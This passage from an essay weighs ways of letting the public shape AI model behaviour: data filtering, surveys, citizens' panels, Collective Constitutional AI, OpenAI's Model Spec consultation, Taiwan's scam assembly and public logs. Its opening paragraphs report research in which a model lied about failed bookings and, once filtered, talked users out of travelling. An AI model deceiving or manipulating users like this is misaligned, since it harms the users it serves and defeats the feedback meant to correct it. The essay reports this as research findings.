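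OpenAI's experience shows that a written principle needs a test and somebody with the power to enforce it. The testers who felt the April update was slightly off could advise against a release but couldn't stop it. A community could give an independent panel the right to block a new version or to keep suspicious conversations out of the training data.

The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove conversations it judged harmful, in some runs giving it written principles to apply. This often reduced bad behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour,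 although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

These filters were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would do. Human annotators might notice that a chatbot keeps questioning its users' travel plans, especially if they compared many conversations and could check whether the bookings had gone through. They would find it harder to judge a model that gradually made a community more tolerant of frank answers about drugs. To veto that change, they would have to decide which values the community ought to have, and they may have been using the same model themselves.

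## Comparison with public panels and company consultation

A developer can find out what people want from a model without running an open token scheme. It can survey a sample chosen to resemble the population, or convene a citizens' panel, a group drawn by lot that hears evidence and discusses it before deciding. It can also write the rules itself and invite comments, as OpenAI does. The table compares typical versions of these designs.

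| Design | Who takes part | Depth of judgement | Speed | Resistance to capture | Must the developer obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open token or reputation system | Anyone who joins | Usually one quick choice at a time | Continuous | Weak if people can buy votes or open many accounts | Only in what a smart contract controls, such as payments |
| Representative survey | About a thousand people or more | A few minutes per question | Weeks | Strong against outsiders, weak against whoever writes the questions | No |
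| Citizens' panel | Dozens or hundreds of people | Hours or days, with evidence and discussion | Months | Strong until the draw, but organisers choose the evidence | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| Rules written by a company | Staff, with comments from outside | Long internal review | Days to months | Strong against strangers, but the company can favour itself | The company can rewrite the rules |

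### A million volunteers and a thousand people at random

An open scheme may attract far more people than a survey, but a large crowd can still be unrepresentative. Suppose 40% of the public want the chatbot to answer the teenager's question about drugs frankly, and these people are twice as likely to join the scheme as everyone else. Their share of the volunteers is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.40}{2 \times 0.40 + 0.60} \approx 57\%$$

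Because supporters of frankness are more likely to join, responses from a million volunteers would show a clear majority that doesn't exist, missing the true figure by 17 percentage points. Increasing the number to ten million would make the result more precise but leave this error unchanged. A random sample of 1,000 people typically misses the true figure by about 1.5 points. If supporters were only a tenth more likely to join, the volunteer figure would still be off by 2.3 points.

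The standard historical example is from 1936, when the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million mock ballots and predicted that President Roosevelt would lose with about 43% of the vote. Roosevelt won with 61%.

Surveys have a milder form of the same problem, because many people decline to take part. Reweighting the answers by age, sex or region helps only if the people who take part think like those in the same group who decline.

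### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used a survey of this kind to train a model. Anthropic was already training models with a constitution, a written list of principles. The model uses these principles to compare its own answers, and training favours the ones it rates higher.

About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, voted on proposed principles and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the statements that won broad support across the opinion groups they identified into a public constitution. It shared roughly half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

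The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. This is good evidence that public input can shape a working model without making it less useful. It doesn't show that the participants would have preferred the resulting model. The researchers also still decided how to merge the statements and turn them into principles for training.

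The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. The company said in 2024 that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI also set up a team to collect public feedback and build it into its systems, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's largest published exercise, which compared public views with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

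About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. The researchers chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and prepared four replies to each. Each participant reviewed five to twenty prompts, ranked the replies and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Two random rankings would agree on half of all pairs of replies, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds if OpenAI counted pairs. The company had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Another model might have interpreted the same rules differently.

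Disagreement centred on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two methods of turning it into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher picked up subtleties that the automated method missed, such as a wish for the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method is hard to extend to a much larger crowd.

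The proposals then went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the main results:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
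- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported, until it had done more research and product work.

Less than two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica after all, and chief executive Sam Altman defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The survey may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI itself decided whether and when to allow erotica.

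OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply obeying the survey. Participants ranked replies to particular prompts without being asked to weigh one principle against another, such as freedom to request erotica against children's safety, or to consider wider dangers such as mass political manipulation. This argument supports better consultation as much as company control, because a panel could have heard about those risks before deciding. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts may not give its decisions enough legitimacy.

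### Who decides what is in the Model Spec

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the spec so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The spec now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

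Because these values can conflict, the Spec also needs an order of authority. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set out five levels. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then instructions from developers, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version keeps this order essentially unchanged.

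OpenAI can vary system rules by age, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists extra protections for users under 18 among the rules that users and developers can't override. So OpenAI sets the limits on how frank an answer to the teenager can be, although a user can ask for a warmer or blunter tone within them.

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec. A broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version, and dozens of employees have written parts of the text. Outside comments are one of several reasons for revisions. The company is again asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but those who comment don't get a vote. The revision kept the red line that "humanity should be in control of how AI is used", although in practice a few departments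 of one company decide how to apply it.

AI companies can make large changes by themselves. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI dropped whole sections on loving humanity and being curious from its Model Spec, although parts of them survive elsewhere. OpenAI described the change as removing style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not style. OpenAI also moved the instruction to control side effects from the root level to the user level.

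Under the new passage most relevant to changing values, the model should not decide privately what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. It may point out consequences and encourage reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what someone will eventually decide as a decision already made. This rules out anticipating moral progress in the way ProgressGym tested, at least on the model's own initiative. If society's values change, OpenAI has to notice and revise the rules or the training.

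A company can make such revisions quickly and consider safety information that it can't publish. Clear rules also let outsiders tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or the result of a policy. But even with written rules, a model's behaviour still depends heavily on training. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI also accepts that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

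### Taiwan's assembly on online scams

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025) that no small group inside a company can decide what alignment should mean for everyone. Tang's main example is a citizens' assembly on scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. In March 2024, Tang had seen one on Facebook in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, appeared to give investment advice in Mandarin.

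The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, asking what the country should do. From the respondents, it chose a group of 447 that matched the population in age, education, region and occupation. They met online in groups of ten and looked for proposals that people with different views could find reasonable. According to Tang, new laws had unanimous support in parliament within months, and by 2025 "the scam ads were gone".

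Taiwan did pass a law against fraud in July 2024, which requires large online platforms to verify advertisers. The claim that the advertisements had gone seems too strong, since in May 2025 the digital ministry fined Meta, which owns Facebook, for failing to disclose who had commissioned or paid for some advertisements. The assembly's contribution is also hard to judge, because widespread fraud had already given politicians a strong reason to act.

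The assembly's members were selected carefully but not fully at random. About one person joined for every 450 messages sent, so people with time to spare and an interest in politics may have been more likely to take part. Matching members by age or occupation wouldn't correct for that.

The assembly considered what a country should require of online platforms, not how a model should answer its users. Its proposals became binding because parliament could pass a law and a ministry could fine companies that broke it. An AI company that consults a similar panel can ignore the result. Tang proposes adding transparent logs, AI assistants adapted to particular communities, and oversight by representative groups of citizens. These could make it easier to see when a company ignores a decision, but the company would still need a legal or commercial reason to comply.

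### Who "the public" is

In *Who is the public?*, Jessica Dai (2026) proposes turning public feedback into evaluations of AI systems, so that the public can gain influence without waiting for a developer's permission. Dai argues that the people who build AI differ from nearly everyone else in their beliefs and priorities, and that decision-makers seldom listen to the public even though it has useful things to say about its experience of AI. Evaluations, however, can influence important decisions. For example, an outside group could publish a test of how well chatbots handle problems that people have reported, and companies, customers and regulators could respond to the scores.

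Dai's main reservation is that "the public" can mean several different groups, and the choice of group affects which problems come up. One such group is a product's users. Dai has studied posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and thinks they were informative at the time about ChatGPT's users and their concerns. Records of real use show what people do outside an experiment, but they don't show why somebody asked a question or what happened afterwards, and they leave out people who avoid the product.

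Researchers can also recruit people for a study, which lets them ask precise questions but in a less natural setting. Pay also affects who agrees to take part. Dai writes that a typical academic study offers at most $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states but can be a significant sum elsewhere. The conference participants weren't sure how this affected their data.

Opinion polls have similar problems, and Dai trusts them only for broad impressions, though these can still be valuable. One speaker at the conference showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that surveyed only its users could therefore get the opposite result from one that surveyed the whole country.

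The question about the teenager has the same difficulty. Teenagers are the most affected but may be too young to join a token scheme or a panel. Parents, doctors and people who have lost somebody to drugs also have a special interest, and other taxpayers may have to pay for treatment. A random sample of adults represents the adult population well, but it doesn't settle whether all adults should have an equal say on this question. Open enrolment doesn't settle it either, because it leaves the choice to whoever turns up.

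People who come forward uninvited are nevertheless good at finding problems. If 300 parents report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose for their children, the developer should investigate, even if those parents are nothing like a random sample. But the developer can't conclude from their reports how common the problem is, or what the country as a whole wants the chatbot to do.

### The case for a blockchain

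In every survey and panel described above, participants had to trust the organiser. The strongest argument for a blockchain is that the organiser may have the most to gain from cheating. A company that dislikes a vote's result could exclude some participants afterwards, change the counting rule or delay publication until people lose interest.

A smart contract can fix the counting rule and the deadline before anyone votes. Its creators can't change these during the vote unless they kept the power to replace the contract, and outsiders can see if they use that power. The record can survive the organiser's bankruptcy or a government's order to delete it, because many computers hold copies. The contract can also pay people in many countries directly, including some who have no bank account.

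Decentralisation would matter most to groups that have no institution they all trust, such as communities on opposite sides of a conflict that want to train a model together. For most other schemes, payment is a weaker reason to decentralise, because recipients usually need to exchange tokens for local money before they can spend them, and the tokens may lose value before then.

A signed public log can give outsiders many of the same assurances. For each new entry, the organiser calculates a hash that also covers the previous one:

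$$h_n = \text{Hash}(h_{n-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_n)$$

The organiser then signs $h_n$ and publishes it. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can prove that somebody altered the record. A small organisation can run such a log on an ordinary server, without tokens. The web already depends on similar logs. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required newly issued certificates, which prove a website's identity, to appear in public logs so that others can spot false ones.

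The organiser could still show different versions of the log to different people, or refuse to record an inconvenient entry. An independent auditor can deal with much of this by comparing the hashes that different people have received, collecting complaints and privately checking a sample of the original votes. If people fear that the auditor and the organiser will collude, the organiser can also put the latest hash on an established blockchain once per round. This needs no new token, so it avoids the concentration of votes found in token schemes.

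Tracking changes to published rules may not require a log or a blockchain. Mowshowitz could identify what OpenAI had changed by comparing two dated versions of the Model Spec. OpenAI also lets anyone copy the Spec, so it would have trouble quietly rewriting an old version. Neither a log nor a blockchain can show whether the company trained the model on those rules.

A public log is probably the better choice for a developer that wants to consult the public in a country with working courts and auditors. A full blockchain scheme makes more sense if participants have good reason to distrust every available auditor, or if payments must go out without anyone's approval.

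### A random panel with a public record

The designs can also cover for one another's weaknesses. A developer could combine them like this:

1. Anyone can report a problem or propose a question, and a published rule puts the most widely supported ones on the agenda.
2. The organiser publishes a hash of the numbered list of candidates for the panel. Later, a public lottery supplies the random numbers that pick the members, so nobody can choose them in advance.
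3. The members hear evidence from people who disagree, with the material open to everyone, and vote by secret ballot.
4. An auditor confirms the totals, and the organiser enters the decision and the main arguments in a public log.
5. The developer has 60 days to adopt the decision or publish its reasons for refusing.
6. Outsiders test the next version of the model on questions that the panel approved.

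Volunteers would find problems, and a more representative group would decide what to do about them. The public record would include the draw, the vote totals and the developer's reply, but not how each member voted.

It would also be hard for a faction to gain control of such a panel. A faction that makes up 40% of the population has about a 2% chance of winning a majority on a random panel of 100, compared with 32% among the five validators in the earlier example. Organisers could still bias the evidence, and lobbyists could approach the members once their names were known. Organisers could limit the first risk by letting opposing groups choose some of the experts, and the second by selecting new members for each question.

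Panels are too slow and expensive for monthly use, so short surveys could track opinion between them. A developer could ask a new random sample the same question every few months and call another panel if the answers clearly changed. The panel could then discuss why.

The 60-day rule requires a developer to answer the panel but not to obey it. A developer could go further and sign a contract that lets an independent trustee block a release, or a legislature could require this for certain decisions. Communities with their own models could write the panel's powers into their founding rules. In a survey based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, the Decentralization Research Center concluded that alternatives to concentrated AI do not need to match the most advanced models. A town or a patients' association might reasonably accept a less capable assistant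 if its members could decide how the assistant behaves. Its panel could then instruct the people who run the model, which Dobby's 650,000 registered participants seem not to have been able to do.
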